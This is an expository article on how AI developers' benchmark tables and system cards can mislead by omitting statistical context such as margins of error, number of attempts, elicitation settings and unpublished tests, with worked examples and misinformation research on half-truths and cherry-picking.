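# Selective omission of statistical context in AI evaluation reports

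## What a reader needs to know to interpret an AI test score

Selective omission of statistical context is a problem in the reporting of AI test results. A developer publishes accurate figures but leaves out information readers need to judge them, such as how many questions the test had, how many tries the model got, or which other tests the developer ran and did not publish. The omission is selective when it depends on what the results show, which can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead. Misinformation researchers study a similar practice called cherry-picking, in which a speaker supports a claim with true but unrepresentative facts.

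Most of the figures in question are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage answered correctly. Both companies and universities write benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) looked at the benchmarks that 11 prominent developers highlighted in 2025 and found that 44% of the benchmark authors were in industry and 39% in academia.

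The public mostly sees these scores in release announcements, the blog posts or press releases for new models, which usually include a short benchmark table. Baack and colleagues argue that these announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers in defining the state of the art, and that the benchmarks in them are probably a curated subset of those the developer ran internally. Journalists then repeat the claims. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported, on the company's word, that the model had outscored all other frontier models in tests of software engineering, cybersecurity, science and several other fields.

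The longer document is the system card, a developer's report on a released AI system that covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Shorter versions are often called model cards. In *Path to Astra*, a notice published ahead of that release, OpenAI promised more detail on its safety, security and alignment testing in the system card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 system and model cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. A detail missing from the announcement may therefore be in the card, where a hurried reader is unlikely to find it, or it may be in neither document. The original template for model cards does not prescribe how developers should tie each capability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, as Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025).

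People outside the laboratories use evaluation reports to make decisions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the reports' users. The interviews in *More than Marketing?* (2024) suggest that practitioners use scores more to rule models out than to choose them, and that a high score is not enough to secure deployment. If so, a difference of a couple of points matters most when a model is near the minimum score a user will accept.

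### Two models and 500 questions

Suppose a table in a release announcement lists scores of 82% for Model A, the new model, and 80% for Model B, a rival, on a test of 500 questions. Model A got 410 questions right and Model B got 400, a lead of ten questions.

Chance enters such a result in two ways. The test's authors could have written a different 500 questions of the same kind, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The standard error measures how far a score typically moves for these reasons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

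standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points, for Model A and √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 1.8 points, for Model B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of a score and shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved it. Model A's interval runs from about 79% to 85%.

But readers will use the table to compare the two models, so they need the interval around the difference in scores. If the scores come from independent samples of questions, their squared standard errors add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The interval around the two-point lead then runs from about −3 to +7. The data are consistent with Model A being as much as seven points better or Model B being as much as three points better. The results therefore don't establish which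 model is better, or that the two are equal.

Treating the scores as independent throws information away if both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard batch of questions would lower both scores together, and that shared movement cancels out when one subtracts question by question. Miller writes the paired version with a correlation r between the two models' scores:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

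With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to about 1.75 and the interval narrows to roughly −1.4 to +5.4. How much it narrows depends on how often the models disagree. If Model A alone got 30 questions right and Model B alone got 20, the interval is about −0.8 to +4.8, and the lead could still be chance. If Model A alone got 12 right and Model B alone got 2, the interval is about +0.5 to +3.5, which excludes zero. Both patterns produce the same published scores of 82% and 80%, so a reader needs the question-by-question results, or at least the correlation, to tell which occurred. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), summarizing recent work, reports that paired analysis can increase statistical power by up to several times.

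Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time. The same formula gives about 2,200 questions for a two-point difference.

These intervals treat the 500 questions as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on that population from accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark questions. Accuracy on the fixed set has a narrower interval, because the only variation left is in the models' answers, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population. A buyer whose own questions are not on the test presumably cares about accuracy on the population.

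### What the table may leave out

The margin worked out above is close to a best case. Suppose the 500 questions came in groups of ten, each about one passage. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once, so the test gives less information than 500 unrelated questions would. If Model A got either every question in a group right or every one wrong, its standard error would be 5.4 points. On DROP, a reading test built this way, Miller found that allowing for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual formula also understates uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of the model that grades the answers, and researchers seldom measure this, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines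 Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026).

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* observes that when developers do draw error bars, they usually show one standard error rather than a 95% confidence interval. Readers can easily miss this. If Model A had scored 84%, its one-standard-error bar would not have touched Model B's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two scores would still have included zero.

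Even a rough error figure can help a reader judge whether a gap between scores could be due to chance. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a test of scientific work. The new model scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The new model's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap of about four points between the two older models could easily be.

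The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score much more than sampling error does. A model that solves a certain task 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.8⁵). A single-attempt score is the average success rate of individual tries, and averaging several trials makes it steadier without raising it. An any-success-in-k score, often written pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. Under majority voting, the model answers several times and only its most common answer counts.

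| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in five | At least three successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The last column uses strict majority voting, which raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. A right answer with a fifth of the votes can still be the most common answer if the wrong votes are split among many answers.

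The appropriate score depends on how the model will be used. A programmer with good automatic checks can discard failed tries, and a hacker needs to break in only once. Someone asking a medical question gets one answer and may be unable to tell whether it is good. If Model A's 82% counted any success in five tries, a model with a 29% chance of success per try on each question could reach it. A reader also cannot convert one kind of score into another. A model that always solves the same 410 questions and never the other 90 scores 82% however many tries it gets, while a model with an 82% chance per try on every question scores almost 100% when any success in five tries counts.

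Any-success-in-k scoring, which applies to each task separately, is easy to confuse with best-of-k reporting, where a developer publishes the best result among k runs, model variants or tests. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular benchmark platform, that found large companies tried many variants privately and released only the best scores. Model A's developer might likewise have run ten benchmarks. If the two models were equally able, Model A would lead on about five by chance, and a table of only those five would show it winning every time. Picking the highest of several noisy results also inflates the reported score. Developers can have innocent reasons for leaving tests out. A short table has no room for most tests, and omitting a saturated benchmark, where all the leading models score near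 the top, loses little information.

A reader also needs to know about elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's score on one coding benchmark rose from roughly 11.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 30.9% at the highest, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting. Model A's 82% might therefore come from a setting that few customers would pay for. Such a setting is right for testing how dangerous a model could be, but the score is a poor guide to what a customer gets by default. Testers can also tune too closely to the test questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies,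 tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final score. If Model A's developer tried twenty prompts on the same 500 questions and kept the best result, part of the 82% is due to luck.

The same questions apply to the comparator, the model or human group against which a score is set. A developer may never have tested the rival model in its comparison. In the Fable 5 card, according to Digital Applied, Anthropic averaged its own model's scores over five trials at maximum effort and took competitors' figures from their published cards. This approach has some merit, since competitors have every reason to show their own models at their best, but the test conditions may not match. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o listed the model's score of 88.7%, reached with step-by-step reasoning, next to rivals' scores reached without it. Asterisk's *Can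 You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that the caption disclosed GPT-4o's use of this method but obscured the fact that the rivals' scores did not use it.

A reader also needs to know which questions a percentage includes. If Model A refused 50 of the 500 questions and answered 369 correctly, its score would be 82% if its developer left out the refusals and 74% if it counted them as wrong. Outside testers faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, which refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testers compared models twice, once on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and once including the answers that involved Opus 4.8.

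A reader also needs to know which model a score describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of the same model, with additional safeguards on Fable, the one for general use. A score for a version with fewer safeguards may not apply to the version that most people can use. Reports can also name the wrong model. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in which Fable was mislabeled as Mythos. Companies that host a model can also run it in ways that change what it can do, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the provider as well as the version.

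Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is harder to disclose because the developer may not know of it. For example, Model A may have memorised the answers to 50 of the 500 questions because they were in its training data. If it got 360 of the other 450 right, its total is 410, or 82%, but it scored 80% on the questions it had not seen, the same as Model B's overall score. One defence is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a NIST testing programme launched in July 2026 does this.

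No release table could include all of this, and bodies such as ISED, a Canadian government department, are still working out what evaluators should disclose (*What information should AI evaluators share?*). Much of what a table omits is harmless. Knowing the exact number of trials, for example, wouldn't change anyone's view of Fable 5.1's doubled score. But *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively. For Models A and B, readers need the margin of error to tell whether one model is better or the result is too close to call.

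## Theories of misleading with true statements

Every figure in the table for Models A and B is true, yet a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that tests have shown Model A is better. Misinformation researchers disagree about whether their field covers messages like this.

*(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (2023) lists several studies that define misinformation as false, inaccurate or incorrect information. The table is not misinformation under this definition, because Model A did get 410 questions right and Model B did get 400. This narrow definition is attractive because a fact-checker can often determine whether a claim is false without guessing how readers will interpret it.

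Defining misinformation as false statements leaves out some messages that do a lot of damage. In 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran a headline saying that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating why. The headline was true, but it suggested that the vaccine had caused the death, which nobody had evidence for. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), reports that the story was the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of that year. It cites estimates that the story hurt attitudes to vaccination far more than the posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The statement therefore defines misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless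 of its source or intention".

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also chose a broad definition. Its report, *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), defines misinformation about science as information that "asserts or implies" claims at odds with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. An accurate headline can therefore qualify if it implies such a claim. The committee left intent out of the definition on the grounds that intent belongs to the person sharing the information and is hard to establish once many people have passed it on. It also left out harm, partly because researchers are still working out how much harm misinformation does. Researchers are far from agreeing on a definition, and one review that the committee cites found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research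 alone.

Neither of these broad definitions explains how to tell whether something is misleading. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a scheme for labelling public messages, gives a definition that can be applied. It defines misleadingness as the extent to which the interpretation a message encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context support. Yi's example is a political post with correct figures for the US poverty rate under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encourages readers to think that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. The evidence doesn't support such a simple explanation once it includes the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes that came with it and the choice of poverty measure.

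The table encourages readers to conclude that Model A is better than Model B, although the evidence indicates that the result is too close to call. Misleadingness in Yi's sense comes in degrees, so the same table would mislead less if Model A were ahead by four points, and hardly at all if it were ahead by ten.

### Can anyone apply the wide definition impartially?

Critics of the wide definition doubt that anyone can judge reliably what is misleading. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, one writer calls the idea of misleading content "hopelessly subjective", because what misleads one person may not mislead another. If the writer and the paper's critics each found the other's work misleading, the definition would cover both the paper and the replies.

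*Misinformation Mistakes*, by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, argues that people who write about misinformation tend to bundle well-established claims with uncertain ones and then condemn anyone who doubts any part of the bundle. It is well established that COVID-19 killed millions of people, but not that every COVID-19 vaccine benefits everyone, in any number of doses. Winsberg also found factual errors in a book on how to stop misinformation by another philosopher, Paul Thagard. Thagard wrote, for instance, that clinical trials had shown the vaccines to be effective at preventing the spread of the virus, but Winsberg says that no trial had shown this.

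The philosopher Daniel Williams has argued that "there can't be a science of misleading content", a claim the National Academies quote in order to answer it. Williams accepts that true information can be harmful. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (Williams, 2022), he argues that attention to misinformation distracts from more important ways in which information can mislead. But selection and framing are everywhere, including in good newspapers and scientific papers. If nearly every message leaves out something relevant, researchers who label some messages misleading are choosing which ones to single out, and their politics may guide that choice.

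The National Academies concede that worries about defining and measuring misinformation are valid. But they argue that scholars have studied rumour, propaganda and manufactured doubt for decades, so the field is neither new nor a reaction to the 2016 elections. That is a fair answer to the charge that the field is a fad, but it doesn't show that the field's judgements are impartial.

A more useful reply is to make each judgement easy to check. *Misinformed about misinformation* asks researchers to be open about the assumptions that lead them to call content misleading. Yi's scheme partly does this by recording, for each message, the likely interpretation, the supported interpretation and the evidence. The scheme still requires judgement, but a critic can say which of the three is wrong.

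Test scores also seem easier to judge than political posts. The conclusion that the evidence supports about Models A and B comes from applying a formula to the question-by-question results, and the developers of both models would get the same interval. It is less certain what the table encourages readers to believe, but one can find out by asking a sample of them.

The bigger obstacle with AI reports is getting the evidence at all. Yi gave five AI models a claim and a short description of its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence. Between 84% and 97% of the models' descriptions of what a reader would take away fully matched the reference answer. The models were much worse at recognising that a message misled by omission. The best of them scored 0.46 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This makes sense, since the text of a message shows what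 it suggests but often gives no sign of what is missing.

Computer scientists have tried to recover omitted information from other sources. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each news article with similar articles from the days before it, then used a language model to judge whether each omission looked like ordinary summarising or manipulation. Adding this step to existing misinformation detectors improved their accuracy by about 5% on average. The approach works for news because several outlets cover the same event. Nobody else publishes the results of a developer's private tests, so a reader of a release announcement has much less to compare it with.

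### Lies, palters, half-truths and silence

Ways of misleading people differ in how much the speaker says. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) illustrates them with a recruiter who has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, qualified. The recruiter wants Claire to think there are strong alternatives so that she accepts a lower offer.

The recruiter could lie and say that three other people would be just as welcome. Or the recruiter could palter, which means deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. For example, the recruiter could tell Claire that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. If Claire remarks that there must be many other qualified candidates, the recruiter could also say nothing, which Rogers and colleagues call a lie by omission. A lie by omission only works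 if Claire already holds the false belief and doesn't ask about it, whereas a palter can create the belief.

Their comparison covers lies, palters and lies by omission, but not half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out, whether or not the speaker intends it. Anyone assessing AI reports needs that category, because outsiders rarely know what a developer intended. For the same reason, it helps to use the term "pure omission" for saying nothing at all about a matter, without assuming that the silence is a lie.

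| | Lie | Palter | Half-truth | Pure omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the specific claim true? | No | Yes | Yes | There is no claim |
| Does the speaker address the issue? | Directly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Must the speaker intend to deceive? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Example | The developer says Model A scored 86% | The developer knows the two-point lead may be chance, and prints it so that buyers will think Model A is better | The developer prints the same lead without having worked out the margin of error | The developer tested Model A for security flaws and says nothing about security |

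A reader who has only the table cannot distinguish between the palter and the half-truth in the last row, and both misinform the reader equally.

Whether an omission is a half-truth or a pure omission depends on what the developer has chosen to talk about. Suppose Model A's developer ran ten coding tests and published only the five that Model A won. This is a half-truth, because the missing tests make the developer's claim about coding misleading. If the announcement never mentions security, leaving out a security test is a pure omission. But a broad claim, such as calling Model A "our safest model yet," can also cover security, and omitting a bad security result is then a half-truth. The law tends to treat half-truths more severely than silence.

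### What a benchmark table implies

Paltering works because listeners normally expect speakers to be helpful. Rogers and colleagues say that active forms of deception exploit the norms of conversation. The standard account of those norms comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people interpret each other on the assumption that everyone is cooperating. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant and express themselves clearly.

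Listeners work out things that a speaker hasn't said by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that the student came to tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the teacher knows the student's work and, wanting to be helpful, would mention any philosophical ability. The reader therefore concludes that the student is not good at philosophy. Grice used the term "implicature" for a conclusion like this, which the teacher conveys without stating.

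The gap in the letter is obvious, and the reader is meant to notice it. Grice also noted that speakers who break a norm quietly are liable to mislead. A developer who runs ten tests and publishes a table of five breaks the norm in this way. Readers can't see from the table that there were other tests, so they go on assuming that the developer has provided what the comparison requires.

A developer who prints such a table implies several things:

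- These are the tests that matter for comparing the models, and no equally relevant test came out differently.
- The differences are big enough to be worth a reader's attention. There would be little point in reporting a two-point lead that might be chance.
- Scores in the same row come from comparable conditions, though in OpenAI's table for GPT-4o they did not.
- The scores are about as precise as they look. A figure of 82.4% suggests that the tenths mean something.

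One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "Model A beat Model B on these five tests, which we picked from ten because Model A won them" is odd but consistent, and it removes the impression that Model A is generally better without changing any score. The misleading claim in the original table was therefore implied rather than stated, so checking each number against the developer's records would not find it.

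How strongly a table implies these things depends on what kind of document readers think they are reading. Readers don't expect an advertisement to list a product's weaknesses, so those who treat a release announcement as an advertisement may not assume that the five tests are representative. But announcements have also taken over part of the role of scientific papers, as Baack and colleagues argue, and readers expect a paper to report unfavorable results. A system card creates a stronger expectation because the developer presents it as an account of how the model performed in testing. The same omission can therefore mislead more in a system card than in a release announcement.

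### How common selective presentation is

The best available counts of misleading tactics come from claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 such claims in 51 languages, published between 2019 and 2024. They labelled 20.4% as cherry-picking, which they define as choosing data or cases that support a position while ignoring relevant ones that contradict it. Cherry-picking was the fifth most common of 48 persuasion strategies, after emotional appeals, appeals to authority, appeals to fear and false attribution. Another 11.4% of claims lacked context and 3.4% used misleading statistics.

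Fact-checkers rated 76.3% of the claims false and only 4.3% true, with the rest unclear. A false claim can also involve cherry-picking, so the figures above don't mean that a fifth of the claims were true but selective. GPT-4o identified up to five tactics in each claim, and two researchers then grouped the tactics into the 48 strategies, so the percentages overlap and depend on which tactics GPT-4o identified.

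Yi gave each message one main mechanism, which is a more relevant measure. Of 2,052 misleading messages, 361 (17.6%) misled mainly through omission or selective presentation, and 330 mainly through fabrication or alteration. The most common mechanism, at 24.8%, was unsupported inference, where a message encourages a conclusion that its facts can't support. Here too an AI model proposed the labels, though people checked them.

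Both samples consist mostly of claims that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, many of them about politics or health. The samples show that omission is a common way to mislead in public argument, perhaps about as common as making things up, but they don't show how often AI developers mislead this way.

### Why suspicious readers might force disclosure

In Grice's account, readers trust the speaker and take silence to mean there is nothing important to add. Economists have studied readers who instead take silence to mean bad news. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if readers are suspicious enough, a seller who cannot lie will reveal everything.

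Suppose a developer has run a reliability test on a new model, and readers know it has. The score is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing, and it wants readers to think as highly of the model as possible.

1. Suppose that readers at first treat silence as no information and assume the average score, 75. A developer with a 90 or an 80 does better by publishing.
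2. Readers realise this. A silent developer must have a 60 or a 70, so they now assume 65.
3. A developer with a 70 is now better off publishing too.
4. Only a developer with a 60 has any reason to stay silent, so readers take silence to mean 60.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without a law requiring disclosure. By the end, the developer with a 60 gains nothing by hiding the score, and readers know every score whether or not its developer publishes it. If AI reporting worked like this, selective omission would be pointless.

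The argument assumes that readers know the developer has the result and know which results count as good. It also assumes that the developer cannot fake a score, that publishing is free, and that readers will infer that a withheld result is bad, which people in experiments often fail to do.

Even a modest downside to publishing stops the process early. Suppose publishing harms the developer as much as losing six points would, because it would reveal secret test questions or help a rival. A developer with an 80 still publishes, since 74 is better than the 65 that readers would otherwise assume. A developer with a 70 stays silent, since publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 64. Developers with a 60 or a 70 now both stay silent, and the one with a 70 has a legitimate reason.

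### When readers do not know which tests exist

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that readers know whether the seller has the relevant information. If a developer might never have run the reliability test, readers can't be sure that a missing result means a bad score, so a developer with a bad score can leave it out.

Suppose there are 800 developers, and half ran the test. Of the 400 that ran it, 100 scored 60, 100 scored 70, 100 scored 80 and 100 scored 90. The 400 that didn't run it would have averaged 75. If only those with an 80 or a 90 publish, the silent group consists of the 400 developers with an average of 75, the 100 with a 60 and the 100 with a 70, which gives an overall average of 71.7. Readers who reason perfectly will assume a score of 71.7 when a developer publishes nothing. Staying silent is therefore better than publishing a 70 but worse than publishing an 80, so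 nobody has a reason to change and the unravelling stops.

How much a developer can hide depends on how likely readers think it is that the developer ran the test:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores it gains by hiding | What readers assume from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 60 |
| 90% | 60 | 64.6 |
| 50% | 60 and 70 | 71.7 |
| 10% | 60 and 70 | 74.5 |

These perfectly rational readers are right on average because their errors cancel out. In the 50% case, they overrate the model with a 60 by almost 12 points and underrate the untested models by about three points each. Developers that never ran the test are therefore underrated because others ran it and hid the result. Real readers who treat silence as no information will assume a score of 75 and overrate the silent group as a whole.

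Dye's model fits AI reports well, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran. It also suggests that readers can reasonably be suspicious when, for example, a developer reported a certain test for its last three models but leaves it out for the fourth. Readers then have good reason to think that the developer ran the test again, so the omission is closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom. They have the same reason if the developer published a list of planned tests in advance and one is missing from the report.

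### When there is room for only some of the evidence

Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (1990) modeled a sender who has several pieces of evidence but can show only some of them, and asked how much freedom the sender should have to choose. They found that giving the sender less choice can leave the reader better informed.

Suppose a reader thinks Model A is equally likely to be better than Model B or only as good. Model A has an 80% chance of winning each test if it is better, and a 50% chance if the two are equally good. The developer runs ten independent tests, has room to report three, and publishes three wins.

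If someone else fixed the three tests beforehand, three wins are fairly strong evidence. A better model would win all three 51% of the time (0.8³) and an equal one 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so the reader should now be about 80% confident that Model A is better. If the developer chose the three tests after seeing all ten results, Model A needed only three wins out of ten. A better model would almost always win at least three, and an equal one would do so about 95% of the time, so the reader should be only about 51% confident, barely more than before.

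The published table is the same whether the tests were fixed beforehand or picked by the developer. A reader who wrongly assumes they were fixed ends up 80% confident when the evidence supports 51% confidence. That difference measures misleadingness in Yi's sense.

Suspicion doesn't help this reader much. There are far more benchmarks than any announcement could hold, and every developer leaves most of them out, so it would be absurd to treat every missing test as a loss. It would help a great deal to know that there were ten tests, and who picked the three and when, all of which a developer can state in one sentence.

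Limited space may excuse leaving a result out of a short table in a release announcement, but it is a weak excuse in a 30,000-word system card and weaker still in a downloadable data file. A developer that omits the result from all three needs another reason, such as a drawback to revealing it.

Rivals can reveal some of what a developer omits. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even naive readers can reach the right conclusion if informed parties with opposing interests compete to persuade them, since each will publish what the other leaves out. Model B's developer would gladly publish the five coding tests that Model A lost, and can do so if the tests are public and it has access to Model A. But it can't report on tests that only Model A's developer can run, or on versions of Model A that its developer tried and never released.

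### When an omission counts as cherry-picking

Every report leaves things out, so an account of cherry-picking has to say which omissions it covers. Three conditions follow from the theories above:

1. The information was available to the developer.
2. It would change the conclusion that a reasonable reader draws.
3. The choice of what to leave out favours one side.

Availability matters because nobody can select from evidence they don't have. If Model A's developer doesn't know that 50 of the test questions were in the training data, leaving this out of the report is not cherry-picking, even though the score misleads. A margin of error counts as available even if the developer hasn't calculated it, because it can do so in minutes from results it already holds. The results of a test it never ran don't count as available. A developer can be criticised for avoiding a test because it fears the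 result, but that is a different fault from hiding a result.

Information that would change one conclusion may not change another. The margin of error would change the verdict on Models A and B, but not on a model that had doubled its predecessor's score. It also depends on the reader's purpose, since a buyer who requires at least 81% has a use for the margin that a casual reader doesn't. Critics of the wide definition would point out that calling the reader "reasonable" leaves some room for argument. Naming the reader and the decision, such as a hospital choosing between two models, leaves less.

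The hardest condition to check is that the choice of what to report favours one side. It helps to ask whether the developer would have published the result if it had come out the other way. The answer is yes for a developer that reports the same ten tests for every model whatever the results, even if ten other tests would have been more informative. It is also yes for one that drops a saturated benchmark, but no for one that drops only the tests on which its model was outperformed. An outsider usually can't tell from a single report and has to compare several or obtain the omitted results.

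Leaving out margins of error is a borderline case. It tends to favour the developer making an announcement, because announcements mostly present leads, and without margins a lead looks more certain than it is. But it fits the account less well than leaving out tests that the developer's model lost, because a developer that never publishes margins would probably have left them out whatever the results.

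None of the conditions requires intent. An omission can favour one side without anyone planning it. Suppose each of five teams at a company drops its least impressive result to save space, thinking one missing test can't matter. The final table is as one-sided as if an executive had ordered the omissions, and readers are just as likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

Intent is also hard to prove. Van der Linden and colleagues note that establishing a motive often requires legal or historical documents. Attempts to infer it from the message itself tend to be circular. Yi, for example, defines "distortive" communication as steering readers towards an interpretation that the evidence doesn't support, which is nearly the definition of misleadingness. This overlap helps explain why 73.1% of the misleading messages in Yi's data had a distortive intent and none of the non-misleading ones did.

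Mixing the two questions would also make judgments about whether a company's figures are misleading depend on people's opinion of the company. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* suggests that some disputes over whether a claim is true may be disputes about the motives of the person making it. Someone who distrusts Model A's developer and someone who admires it should still be able to agree that a two-point lead on 500 questions is too small to show which model is better.

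Intent matters for blame, and a half-truth is a palter only if it is meant to mislead. Showing intent would require evidence from outside the report, such as a message in which an employee warns that the lead is probably noise and a manager decides to publish it without the margin of error.

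## Experiments on how selective facts affect readers

A true but selective message misleads people only if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have tested this with news headlines, property negotiations, medical abstracts and a guessing game, giving different people different versions of a message and asking what they think. None of the experiments below used an AI benchmark table, so their relevance depends on how similar their participants were to readers of AI reports.

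### True headlines that reached more people than false ones

In the largest of these studies, published in *Science* in 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined how much vaccine-related links on Facebook had made Americans less willing to get vaccinated. The study includes the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. They defined a link's impact as depending on how persuasive it is and how many people see it.

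The researchers first showed thousands of people randomly assigned headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured whether the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on features such as plausibility and political slant. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one feature reliably predicted the effect on intentions: how strongly a headline suggested the vaccine was bad for people's health. CIDRAP's *Study* adds that such headlines lowered intentions whether or not they were true. The researchers then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely between January and March 2021, and combined each prediction with Facebook's count of views.

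They estimated that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Vaccine-sceptical links that nobody had flagged lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged links lowered intentions more per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views in the data, or 0.3%, while the Tribune story alone received 54.9 million.

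A rough calculation shows how exposure produces this ratio. The flagged links had about 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. CIDRAP reports that false claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points. Averaged over all US users, that is 1.5 × 8.7 / 233, or about 0.06 points, close to the published 0.05. If each view of an unflagged sceptical link lowered intentions by one point, a drop of 2.28 points would take about 530 million views, and CIDRAP says these links had hundreds of millions. The calculation assumes that a tenth alarming headline affects a reader as much as the first, which is probably too simple.

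The 46-fold figure doesn't measure the harm done by selective omission, because the "unflagged" links were only those that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, and they could include false stories that nobody checked as well as fair reports of real risks. The researchers also predicted most of the effects instead of measuring them, and those effects were on people's intentions to get vaccinated, which they may not have acted on. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen this content.

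Allen also gives an example closer to missing statistical context. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Leaving out the number of questions in a benchmark has a similar effect, because readers can't tell how little evidence there is.

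The study's clearest lesson for AI reports is that context does little good where few readers see it. The Tribune article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who see a headline on social media probably never click on it. If many more people see a release announcement than open the system card, a margin of error in the card will correct few of the wrong impressions that the announcement creates. However, a two-point lead on a coding test is much less alarming than a doctor's death, and the Facebook data can't show how strongly readers react to it.

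### Selected facts compared with fabrications

The false and true links on Facebook differed in many ways besides their accuracy. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, made a more controlled comparison. They had language models write positive or negative articles about a subject. Each article used either fabrications, exaggerations, or facts selected from mainstream news coverage. In a randomised experiment, the fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of the selected facts.

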